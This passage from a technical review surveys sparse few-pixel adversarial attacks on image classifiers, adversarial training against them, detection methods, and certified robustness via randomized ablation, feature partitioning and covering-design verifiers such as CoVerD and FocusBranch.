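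These two networks were trained on Sparse-PGD attacks. Training favours anything that makes those attacks fail, whether that is real robustness or a gradient that points to the wrong pixels. Sparse-PGD follows such a gradient to worse pixels, while Sparse-RS keeps a pixel swap only if it helps the attack.

The most informative measurement was how accurately the gradient ranked the contributions of the pixels the attack had already changed. The rank correlation between the gradient and the true contributions was at least 0.36 on the five CIFAR-10 networks where Sparse-PGD won, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won.

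One result doesn't fit this account. On sTRADES, the paper's gradient-guided attack, GRS, left 58.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 61.4% for Sparse-RS, even though every measurement of single steps suggested that using the gradient would weaken the attack. The paper doesn't explain why.

A benchmark confined to gradient attacks would therefore badly misjudge sAT. *AttackBench* (2024) includes only gradient attacks. It runs them under the same conditions on a collection of robust and ordinary networks, and ranks the attacks by how well they find small changes with few queries. The ranking helps a tester choose a gradient attack, but the tester also needs to run a random search.

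GRS also gives the most recent scores for the robust networks, from November 2026. The table counts an image as safe only if neither GRS nor Sparse-AutoAttack made the network misclassify it at 20 pixels.

| Training | Sparse-AutoAttack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (five networks) | 5.2–8.9% | 2.6–7.4% |
| ℓ2 (four networks) | 4.7–13.7% | 3.9–11.1% |
| sAT | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 61.3% | 56.3% |

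On the full ImageNet, four ℓ∞-trained networks kept between 3.2% and 23.4% when the attacks could change 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image.

### Square patches within the same budget

The scores of sAT and sTRADES are probably much too high. Two 3-by-3 squares cover at most 18 pixels, so every attack that uses them is also allowed under a 20-pixel budget. Likewise, two 10-by-10 squares cover at most 200 pixels. Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-AutoAttack both with free choice of pixels and with squares only:

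| Network | Any pixels | Two squares |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (at most 18) |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (at most 200) |

An attacker restricted to squares has fewer options, so a perfect attack would never do better with the restriction than without it. Sparse-AutoAttack did far better with it, which means its unrestricted version missed many successful attacks within its budget. The ImageNet-100 network's robust accuracy at 200 pixels is therefore at most 10.0%, not the 61.2% measured with the unrestricted version.

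For the CIFAR-10 network, the same reasoning gives at most 46.7%, assuming that both tests used the same sTRADES network, as the identical clean accuracies suggest. Adding GRS to the ensemble doesn't close the gap either, since 56.3% of images withstood both.

Zhong and Liu instead present the patch results as a sign that adversarial training protects poorly against kinds of change that a network hasn't seen. That is also true, but these changes are within the budget that the network was supposed to withstand.

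A likely explanation is that a network trained on scattered pixel changes learns to disregard isolated ones, while a solid block still affects it. An attack that chooses pixels one by one would have trouble building such a block, because the first few pixels do little until their neighbours are in place. Patch attacks avoid this problem by moving the whole square at once. Even Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, cut the ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 27.8% when it searched with squares.

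Training on adversarial square patches helps networks resist them. An sTRADES network trained on 3-by-3 patches kept 72.3% accuracy against two such patches, and an ImageNet-100 network trained on 10-by-10 patches kept 35.8%.

### Faster training and why it collapses

Twenty attack steps per batch make sparse adversarial training slow. On one GPU, it takes more than five hours for CIFAR-10 and 325 to 360 hours for ImageNet-100. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried to train with a single step per batch in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*.

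Cutting the number of attack steps used in training from 20 to 1 lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES from 61.7% to 31.0%, and that of sAT from 36.2% to 0.0%. The sAT result is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One such network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly, 90.4% of images after the one-step attack, and none under Sparse-AutoAttack. The one-step attack uses the true label to choose its changes, so the network may have learned to read the label from them, which would explain why the attack raised its accuracy.

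In ℓ∞ and ℓ2, catastrophic overfitting comes from perturbations of the wrong size, and shrinking them can reveal the network's weakness. Zhong and colleagues tried this on three sAT networks trained with one-step attacks, scaling the perturbations down to between 10% and 80% of their full size. Accuracy never fell more than 9 percentage points below its clean value, although Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero on all three networks. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack picks the wrong pixels, and that adjusting the size of the perturbations cannot fix this.

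They also found that the training loss is unusually jagged in ℓ0. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two nearby settings of the network's parameters, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the worst attacks on each. If the network's outputs vary smoothly, the gradients used in training satisfy

$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4C,$$

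where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants of the network. The first term shrinks as the two settings approach each other, but the second need not, because a tiny change in the network can make a completely different set of pixels the best choice.

Two attacks on the same image can differ much more under an ℓ0 budget than under budgets in other norms. At the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets, the ℓ2 distance between two attacks is at most 1.0 for ℓ2 attacks, about 3.5 for ℓ∞ attacks and 6.9 for ℓ1 attacks. For two sparse attacks that each change 120 pixels, with none in common, it can be 26.8. Zhong and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss and found it greater for ℓ0 attacks than for the others, even when the ℓ0 attack could change only one pixel.

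The 20-step version of sAT avoided the collapse partly because it stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, which happens to keep the training gradients from growing too large. Without that rule, it overfitted too.

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. The first is a trade-off loss, which mixes the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one and so gives the unstable part less weight. The second is soft labels, which replace a target such as "frog" with a list of probabilities, in this case a running average of the network's earlier predictions. sTRADES already contains a version of both. The table shows robust accuracy at 20 pixels after one-step training.

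| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% |
| Trade-off loss only | 2.6% |
| sAT with averaged soft labels | 29.3% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% |
| sTRADES with averaged soft labels | 61.4% |
| The same, with random noise added to the training images | 63.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the soft labels. The last version took 50 minutes to train. The same improvements raised the robust accuracy of 20-step sTRADES to 65.5%, with a training time of 5 hours and 22 minutes. Both models gained robustness partly by giving up clean accuracy, which fell to about 82% from the 89.8% of the original sTRADES.

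Smoothing also seems to have made the gradients a more reliable guide for attacks. On the original sTRADES network, the better variant of Sparse-PGD left 20 percentage points more images correctly classified than Sparse-RS did, while the gap on the smoothed one-step network was 2 points. However, Zhong and colleagues leave patches and other grouped changes to future work, so the scores of 63.0% and 65.5% may be overestimates for the same reason as the earlier ones.

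### Training against several norms at once

An attacker can choose which norm limits the perturbation as well as which pixels to change. Tramèr and Boneh had already trained networks against several kinds of attack, using either the most damaging one for each image (MAX) or all of them (AVG). In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) combined the attacks within each step. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) computes ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps from the current image, projects each result back into the budget for its norm, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

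They used ℓ1 instead of ℓ0 for sparse perturbations. On MNIST, an ℓ1 budget of 10 is a stricter test than an ℓ0 budget of ten pixels, because no pixel can change by more than 1, so the ℓ1 budget includes every possible change to ten pixels. Their ℓ1 tests included the Pointwise attack and salt-and-pepper noise, with ten restarts each.

| MNIST classifier | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 2.0 | ℓ1, 10 | All attacks |
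|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| ℓ2-trained | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1-trained | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| AVG | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| ABS (copied) | 8% | 80% | 78% | 8% |
| Binary-ABS (copied) | 77% | 39% | 82% | 39% |

Maini and colleagues copied the figures for the two ABS models from Schott and colleagues instead of running their own attacks. Schott and colleagues had used an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 instead of 2.0 and hadn't restarted their attacks. The ABS entries under ℓ1 are actually results for 12 changed pixels. Each ABS model's entry in the last column is the lowest figure in its row, which is an upper bound on its accuracy against all the attacks together.

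The copied figures in the last column are therefore upper bounds. Any unfairness in the comparison is to MSD, so its lead over both ABS models holds. The ℓ1 column doesn't support the same conclusion, because its entries for ABS and MSD come from different tests.

MAX and AVG suffered from gradient masking. Nearly all the networks in a search over training settings kept more than 50% accuracy when tested only with gradient attacks, and the Pointwise attack caused most of the further drop in accuracy. Only 10% of the MAX runs kept more than 40% accuracy against both gradient attacks and Pointwise, while about 40% of the MSD runs kept more than 50%.

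Maini and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' first layer, where each filter covers 5×5 pixels. In the ℓ∞-trained network, many filters had one large weight and the rest near zero, so they acted as thresholds on a single pixel. Networks with more of these filters were easier to fool with gradient-free attacks. This is consistent with the linear classifier that resisted ℓ∞ changes by concentrating its weight on a few pixels, but the correlation doesn't prove that the filters cause the vulnerability.

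On CIFAR-10, MSD kept 47.0% accuracy against all attacks, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. The sparse part of that test was mild. Its ℓ1 budget was 12, and turning one colour pixel from black to white uses 3, so the attacker could make only four such changes. The result therefore isn't comparable with the 20-pixel scores.

### Detecting sparse attacks

A defender could also try to detect attacked images and reject them. In 2017, Su and colleagues expected detectors based on reducing noise or the number of colours to catch their one-pixel attack about as well as other ℓ0 attacks, but they didn't test this. They objected that detection slows down systems that must react in real time, and that it leaves the network as easy to fool as before.

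*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists several later detectors designed specifically for the one-pixel attack, including one that uses a variational autoencoder. An adaptive test of such a detector is simple. A tester can try every one-pixel change to an extreme colour, as CornerSearch does, and count the images for which at least one such change fools both the classifier and the detector.

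*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of incoming images instead of each image alone. It compares the batch with a set of clean images on how widely the network's internal features spread and how much they vary when random noise is added to each image. It then shuffles the two sets many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, and sets its threshold so that at most 5% of clean batches raise a false alarm.

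USAD detected every batch of 10 CIFAR-10 images altered by ordinary PGD with a budget of 4 on a 0-to-255 scale. Zhou and colleagues then ran an adaptive version of PGD designed to fool the network while keeping USAD's measurements normal. Detection fell to 82% for batches of 10 but stayed above 99% for batches of 20.

They also tested ℓ0 attacks, but the adaptive results are for PGD, which changes every pixel slightly. An adaptive sparse attack would have to fool the classifier and evade the detector while changing only a few pixels, and the PGD results don't measure how hard that is.

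An attacker can also avoid detection when their images are mixed with those of ordinary users. When only ten of the 50 images in a batch had been altered with plain PGD, USAD flagged the batch 35% of the time.

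## Proofs that no few-pixel attack exists

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines an image's robustness radius as the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this radius, so an attack that changes 12 pixels proves that the radius is at most 12. A certificate gives a lower bound. If it proves that no change to 8 or fewer pixels works, the radius is at least 9.

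*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a proof can be trusted, but an image without one isn't necessarily vulnerable to attack.

Neither the ℓ2 bound for ABS nor the recovery theorem of Bafna and colleagues proves that a label will survive a sparse attack.

### Voting on copies with most pixels missing

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get a certificate by changing how the classifier reaches its answer:

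1. Pick $m$ of the image's $d$ pixels at random and mark all the others as missing.
2. Classify what remains with a network trained on such images.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and return the most common label.

The input must distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so the network receives each grey value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$. Black is then $(0,1)$, white is $(1,0)$, and a missing pixel is $(0,0)$.

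Suppose an attacker changes $k$ pixels. There are $\binom{d}{m}$ ways to choose which pixels to keep, and $\binom{d-k}{m}$ of them avoid every changed pixel. The probability that a copy contains at least one changed pixel is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-k}{m}}{\binom{d}{m}}.$$

A copy that keeps none of the changed pixels is identical to the copy of the original image that keeps the same pixels, so the network gives both the same label. The attack can only affect the other copies, and it can't change any label's share of the vote by more than $\Delta$. If the correct label starts with more than $0.5 + \Delta$ of the vote, it still has a majority after the attack.

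For MNIST, $d = 784$, and Levine and Feizi's best setting was $m = 45$. With eight changed pixels,

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{739}{784}\cdot\frac{738}{783}\cdots\frac{732}{777} \approx 0.378.$$

If 90% of the copies of a 7 get the label "7", at least 52.2% still do after any eight-pixel attack, so the image is certified against eight-pixel attacks. With nine changed pixels, $\Delta$ is 0.414, so the share could fall to 48.6% and the proof fails.

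The argument uses only the network's votes, so it covers every attack, including ones not yet invented. But it also has to assume that a single changed pixel could flip the label of any copy that contains it. With 45 pixels kept in each copy, at least one of 12 changed pixels appears in 51% of copies, so even a network that labelled every copy correctly couldn't get a certificate beyond 11 pixels.

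In practice, the classifier can't go through all possible copies, so Levine and Feizi sample 1,000 to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. Each certificate holds with at least 95% probability. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | about 99% | 8 pixels |
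| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

The median includes misclassified images, which lowers it a lot on ImageNet. Among ImageNet images certified for the correct label, the median is 33 pixels.

The choice of $m$ is a compromise. Keeping 100 pixels on MNIST raises accuracy to 98.8% but halves the median certificate to four pixels, because each changed pixel then appears in more copies. Keeping 20 lowers accuracy to 90.3% and the median certificate to three pixels, because the network often can't classify the digit from so few pixels.

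Marking pixels as missing affects the size of the certificate. A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues replaced them with random values, so the input did not show which pixels were real. The method's median certificate was four pixels on MNIST and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, later proved a nearly tight bound, where a tight bound is one that can't be improved using the vote shares alone. Their guarantee also covers a classifier's top few labels, not just the top one. On ImageNet, the true label was guaranteed to stay among the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change any five pixels. Keeping a label in the top three is easier than keeping it first, so this figure isn't comparable with the medians in the table.

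### One network for each group of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd replace the random copies with a fixed division of the input. Their method, feature partition aggregation, splits the pixels into non-overlapping groups, trains a separate network on each group, and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose 28 networks each see a separate set of 28 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, so that changing one pixel can affect only one vote. If 23 networks vote for 7 and five vote for 1, an attacker who changes eight pixels can flip at most eight votes, which leaves 7 ahead by 15 to 13. A ninth could produce a tie, so the certificate covers eight pixels. Counting votes this way involves no sampling and no 5% chance of error, and classifying an image takes 28 small networks instead of 10,000 runs of one network.

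The same argument applies to attacks on the training data. If an attacker tampers with one pixel position in every training image, only the network that reads that position is affected. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) therefore offers a single guarantee that covers altered test inputs, altered training data and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. The guarantee is most useful when different organisations supply different features and one of them may be compromised.

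The paper reports larger guarantees than randomized ablation, even though changed pixels can affect a larger share of its votes. If each vote uses 45 MNIST pixels, eight changed pixels can affect about 46% of the votes in a partition but only 38% in ablation. The advantage probably comes from more accurate votes, since each network specialises in one fixed group of pixels, while the ablation network has to handle any selection.

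### Checking trillions of pixel sets

The proofs from both voting methods apply only to classifiers built for the purpose. To prove that no few-pixel attack exists on an ordinary network, which gives one answer per image, a verifier has to analyse the network itself.

A standard verifier can check one set of pixels at a time. It lets those pixels take any value from 0 to 1, holds the rest fixed, and computes bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the bounds guarantee that the correct label's score stays above all the others, the set is safe. The bounds can be wider than the true range of values, so the check sometimes fails on a safe set.

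Proving that no few-pixel attack exists is difficult because there are so many sets of pixels to check. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and checking them all at a thousand a second would take 77 years.

A network that withstands every change to a block of 50 pixels also withstands every change to any five of them, and one such block contains 2.1 million sets of five. The verifier therefore needs a covering design, a list of blocks that contains every set of $k$ pixels in at least one block. With seven pixels and $k = 2$, for example, these seven blocks cover all 21 pairs:

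$$123,\; 145,\; 167,\; 246,\; 257,\; 347,\; 356.$$

For five pixels on MNIST, a covering with blocks of 50 needs at least 1.15 million blocks, which is a lot but feasible.

Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but the cautious limits get looser as more pixels vary, so more checks fail. Calzone, a verifier from 2023, handles this by splitting blocks when it has to:

1. Check random blocks of many sizes to estimate how often each size passes and how long it takes, then plan the block sizes that should finish soonest.
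2. Cover the image with blocks and check each one.
3. Cover any block that fails with smaller blocks, and check those.
4. If a block of exactly $k$ pixels fails, give it to an exact solver, which either finds an attack or proves that none exists.

Step 4 makes the method complete, so with enough time it always reaches an answer. Calzone handled attacks on up to five pixels, usually within minutes, though the hardest images took up to a few hours.

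Its successor, CoVerD, uses coverings with blocks of different sizes and chooses among candidate coverings by predicting their block sizes. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), which introduced CoVerD, reports that it completed some six-pixel proofs within 42 minutes.

### Tighter bounds and better splitting

CoVerD's checks still let every pixel in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only $k$. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) fixed this. For a linear function, the largest drop that changing $k$ pixels can cause is the sum of the $k$ largest single-pixel drops. If each of 100 pixels can lower the margin by 0.1, CoVerD's check allows for a drop of 10, but a five-pixel attacker can cause a drop of only 0.5.

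They also tried the usual substitute for ℓ0, a suitably scaled ℓ1 budget. This lets the attacker put the whole budget on the most influential pixel, which gives $k$ times the largest contribution, even though in high dimensions the set of allowed changes has almost the same volume as the smallest convex set containing all the $k$-pixel changes. In their tests with more than four pixels, the ℓ1 budget did worse than letting the whole block change.

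The new bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, but the bound can't replace the splitting. For one small CIFAR-10 network, exact verification showed that 61 of 70 correctly classified images withstand any one-pixel change. The bound alone, applied to the whole image at once, proved this for none of them.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) added another way to split the problem. Its verifier can assume that one pixel has changed and bound the effect of changing that pixel and any four others. If this proves the network safe, no five-pixel attack uses that pixel, and the verifier can discard every set that contains it. If only 30 of 784 pixels remain, the number of five-pixel sets to check falls from 2.4 trillion to about 143,000. Where necessary, the verifier then does the same with pairs and triples of pixels. For each image, it estimates from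 samples whether this method or a covering design will be quicker.

With a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved that no five-pixel attack exists in 641 of the 740 cases where nobody had found one. CoVerD with the improved bound proved 375, and the original CoVerD proved 100. On convolutional networks FocusBranch almost always used covering designs, so its advantage there comes largely from checking many blocks at once on GPUs.

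Proofs also depend on correct software. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, had certified some images as safe even though they already had working attacks on them. The mathematics was sound, but the code assumed that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and some of the networks rescale their inputs.

Size remains the main limit. The largest network that Deng and colleagues tested had about 35,000 neurons, and they tested it on ten images with a budget of three pixels. They also tested their one CIFAR-10 network on only ten images with a three-pixel budget, since three colour pixels already contain nine values that can change.

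### How far apart the proofs and attacks are

Deng and colleagues ran attacks and proofs on the same networks and images, so the results are directly comparable. Each table entry gives the number of images with a known attack, the number proved safe and the number undecided. Each network started with 100 test images, and the table leaves out those it misclassified without an attack.

| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
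|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ℓ0-trained | 10 / 90 / 0 | 28 / 70 / 2 | 43 / 52 / 5 | 54 / 29 / 17 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 8 / 91 / 0 | 17 / 81 / 1 | 31 / 47 / 21 | 40 / 13 / 46 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10 / 84 / 0 | 20 / 74 / 0 | 27 / 67 / 0 | 32 / 55 / 7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 18 / 68 / 0 | 26 / 54 / 6 | 32 / 32 / 22 | 39 / 4 / 43 |

At three pixels there is no gap, so these networks' robust accuracies on the 100 images are exact. For the ℓ0-trained network in the first row, the median adversarial distance is exactly six pixels, because more than half the images are safe at five pixels and more than half have an attack at six. But at six pixels, the verifier runs out of time on nearly half the images for two of the networks.

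The gap for randomized ablation is much wider. The median certificate on MNIST was 8 pixels, while the Pointwise attack needed a median of 31 to fool the same classifier or make it abstain. About 85% of copies contain at least one of 31 changed pixels, yet the vote had only just become too close for the classifier to give a label, so many of those copies must still have received the correct label. The proof has to allow for all of them being mislabelled. The attack may also account for part of the gap, since Pointwise often changes more pixels than necessary and Levine and Feizi tried no attack that used the network's gradients.

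They argue that their certificate is tight because 8 pixels is close to the 9 needed to fool an ordinary network. But the relevant comparison is with the voting classifier's own figure of 31, since the ordinary network's robustness doesn't limit the voting classifier's.

Their claim to beat ABS and Binary-ABS under attack depends on which figures one uses. They list medians of 16.5 and 22 pixels for the two models, while Schott and colleagues reported 22 and 36, as given earlier. By Schott and colleagues' figures, Binary-ABS did better than ablation. All of these figures are upper bounds from the same fairly weak attack.

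Figures from different models do settle one kind of question. If one model's certificate is larger than the smallest attack on another, the first model is more robust. The ablation classifier's certified median of 8 pixels is above the 4 that fooled the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, so it is more robust to sparse attacks on the typical digit, and no future attack can reverse that. (Eight pixels is also well below the 25 or so at which people often read a different digit, so the guarantee is unlikely to protect a wrong label.)

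The CIFAR-10 figures aren't enough to tell whether ablation or sTRADES is more robust. Ablation has a median certified robustness of 7 pixels, while an sTRADES network kept 71.6% accuracy when attacks changed 10 pixels. The sTRADES network looks stronger, but a better attack could lower its accuracy, and the ablation classifier may withstand changes to far more pixels than has been proved.
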